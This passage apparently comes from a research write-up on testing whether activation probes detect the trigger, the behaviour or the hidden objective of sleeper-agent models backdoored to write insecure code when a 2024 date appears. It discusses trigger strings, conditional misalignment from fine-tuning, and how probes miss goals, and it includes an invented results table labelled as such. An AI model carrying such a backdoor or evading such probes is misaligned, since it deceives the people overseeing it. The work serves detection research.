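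The matched request has to mention the same vulnerability and ask for the corrected function. Otherwise only one of the two requests would contain words like "exploit", and a probe built from questions about danger might respond to those words.

Another way to run this control is to train a separate model on the educational-insecure dataset. Its answers are the same insecure ones as in the always-on data, but the users ask for insecure code and give a legitimate reason. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained on it write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data, so the behaviour is well matched.

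The intent is not as well matched. *Conditional misalignment* reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on educational-insecure gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the prompt said that the answer was for a class. For GPT-4o, it was only 0.3%. The explanation that makes the request innocent can therefore become a trigger for misalignment, and it would appear in the very prompts that are meant to be innocent. Asking the original sleeper agent avoids this problem because it needs no further training. However, the model might refuse, or write secure code because the year in the prompt is 2023.

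### Rules for scoring

Researchers should fix the probe's direction, sign, layer and threshold before they score any triggered prompt. Anthropic followed this rule for the sign. Some of its probes built from questions with no clear answer would have worked better with the sign reversed, but the researchers didn't reverse it because a defender wouldn't know to do so.

Setting the threshold takes only ordinary prompts, but many of them. With 200 prompts, a cutoff that flags 1% depends on two of them, while with 2,000 it depends on 20. For some of their tests on AI agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues set each detector's threshold on the same negatives they used for testing. That is a fair way to compare detectors, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a threshold chosen in advance would cause. The calibration error that Cooney and colleagues reported is another reason to check the threshold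 on fresh prompts.

Each comparison needs its own result, because an average would hide which comparisons a probe fires in. If a "yes" in the prediction table counts as an AUROC of 1 and a "no" as 0.5, a trigger-string detector, which fires in three of the seven comparisons, averages 0.71. A behaviour predictor fires in three other comparisons and has the same average. An objective detector also averages 0.71 if the unclear cell is a "no".

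Every result should be reported alongside a baseline that searches the prompt for "Current year: 2024". This search should score 1 in the first three comparisons and 0.5 in the other four, and any other score means the prompts contain an error. For the open requests, a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt would be a useful second baseline.

Researchers also have to confirm that the expected behaviour occurs in every condition they score. Asking another model to judge the code may be unreliable. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, asked five open models whether functions were vulnerable. The models gave the same verdict for a vulnerable function and its corrected version in 72–97% of cases. A safer method would be to choose tasks with a known exploit and run it against each answer.

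### When a low score means little

A probe can't find a signal that isn't in the activations at its layer. This matters most for the behaviour predictor, because vulnerabilities may be hard to recognise even in finished code. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) tested eight code models on C programs and their security fixes. Linear probes that classified one program at a time reached an AUROC of at most 0.648. But in 87–88% of matched pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along the average direction from secure to vulnerable code.

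Both results are possible if programs differ from each other much more than a program differs from its own fix. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that the two versions share, with standard deviation $\tau$, and a part of its own, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If vulnerability adds $\delta$ to the score and everything is Gaussian, then

$$P(\text{pair in the right order}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(\sigma^2+\tau^2)}}\right).$$

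For a probe to order 87.5% of matched pairs correctly and have an AUROC of 0.648, $\tau$ would have to be nearly three times $\sigma$. This is only an illustration, since Melo and colleagues calculated the two figures in somewhat different ways. But the example is a good reason to report the share of matched pairs ordered correctly next to each AUROC.

Each comparison also needs a positive control, because a probe can miss a signal that is present. The language probes that Kulumba and colleagues used, for example, missed the coming switch to French in most of the middle layers. As a control, researchers can fit a second probe directly on labelled prompts from the model being tested, at the same layer and token. If only the second probe works, the original missed a signal that was there. If both fail, the comparison is inconclusive.

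### How many prompts

With $n$ test prompts and $n$ matched prompts, there are $n^2$ pairs to rank. If the probe is only guessing, the number of correctly ranked pairs has variance $n^2(2n+1)/12$. Dividing by $n^4$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the AUROC:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2n+1}{12n^2}}$$

The standard deviation of a useless probe's score is about 0.041 for $n = 100$ prompts per class and 0.029 for $n = 200$. With 100 prompts per class, such a probe will score between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues used samples of this size, so a single score of 0.55 in their tests is no evidence of a signal.

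If the seven comparisons are independent, a useless probe has about a 30% chance ($1 - 0.95^7$) of falling outside the 95% range on at least one of them. Widening each range to 2.69 standard errors on either side lowers this chance to 5%. With 200 prompts per class, the wider range again runs from 0.42 to 0.58, and a probe with a true AUROC of 0.60 would fall outside it nearly 80% of the time. Two hundred prompts per class is therefore a reasonable minimum.

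The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Matching usually makes the real error a little smaller than the formula's estimate, but using twenty rewordings of the same task makes it larger, so the 200 prompts should be 200 different tasks. A paired design also needs many pairs. Wiryadi's probes ranked a vulnerable function above its fixed version in 61–67% of 147 pairs, and the 95% interval for a result of 61% was about 53% to 69%.

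### An invented set of results

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers use 200 prompts per class. They decide beforehand that an AUROC of at least 0.80 means the probe fires, 0.42 to 0.58 means it is silent, and a score between 0.58 and 0.80 is partial. On the original test, which compares coding questions from 2024 with coding questions from 2023, the probe scores 0.99.

| Comparison | Probe AUROC | Text search AUROC | Result for the probe |
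|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered general question | 0.54 | 1.00 | Silent |
| Near-miss prompt | 0.63 | 1.00 | Partial |
| Harmless model, same trigger | 0.93 | 1.00 | Fires |
| Same behaviour, new trigger | 0.71 | 0.50 | Partial |
| Always-on model, no trigger | 0.52 | 0.50 | Silent |
| Insecure code openly requested | 0.55 | 0.50 | Silent |
| Same goal, different behaviour | 0.47 | 0.50 | Silent |

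The positive controls all score above 0.90, and the models behave as expected in every condition.

These results best support the view that the probe mainly detects the trigger condition. It isn't just detecting the trigger string, because it does not fire when the 2024 cue appears with general questions. It does fire on the harmless twin, which writes no vulnerable code and has learned no harmful goal, and this is strong evidence that it neither predicts behaviour nor detects an objective. The probe also does not fire on the always-on model or the open requests. Both involve vulnerable code, and the positive controls found a signal in both, so this is further evidence that the probe does not predict behaviour.

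The 0.71 on the new trigger doesn't quite fit, and at about seven standard errors above chance, it isn't noise. If the probe were responding to the coming vulnerability, it should have fired on the always-on model too. More likely, it is responding to a general signal that some learned condition has been met. Researchers could test this by training another model to respond to the deployment tag with a harmless comment. A score near 0.71 on that model would support this explanation.

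A probe that detected the hidden objective would have produced a very different table, with the harmless twin near 0.5 and the review requests perhaps near 0.9. The high score on review requests would be essential, because a broken probe would also show no signal on the harmless twin and the open requests.

### Where the objective comes from

Even a perfect match with the last column would leave doubt about whether "objective" is the right word. Researchers have to infer a model's goal from what they trained it to do and how it behaves, and the labels in that column depend on this inference.

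Smith and colleagues explain why this is hard. People usually interpret an agent through its beliefs, desires and actions, and can reasonably guess one of these from the other two. For example, we can fairly safely assume that an animal wants food, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this, because it shapes what a model does without guaranteeing a particular belief or motive behind it. The always-on model might approve vulnerable code because it aims to harm users, or because training has taught it to play a character who would, and the probe could fire in both cases.

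Hollinsworth and colleagues accept training as evidence of a belief if the model could do well on the training data only by adopting that belief. Few goals would pass a similar test, because a set of separate habits can usually fit the same examples. Researchers can test the habit explanation by changing the situation, for example by telling the model that an expert will check its code for one particular flaw. If the model switches to a different flaw, its behaviour is harder to explain as a habit. This is still behavioural evidence, and it would support a claim about a goal without the probe.

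A probe can also miss an objective that the model does have. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. Its search might find each of these moves separately, without any part of the program representing "discovered attack". Similarly, a language model's decisions might consistently serve a goal that no single direction in its activations represents. A linear probe would then not detect the goal in the last comparison.
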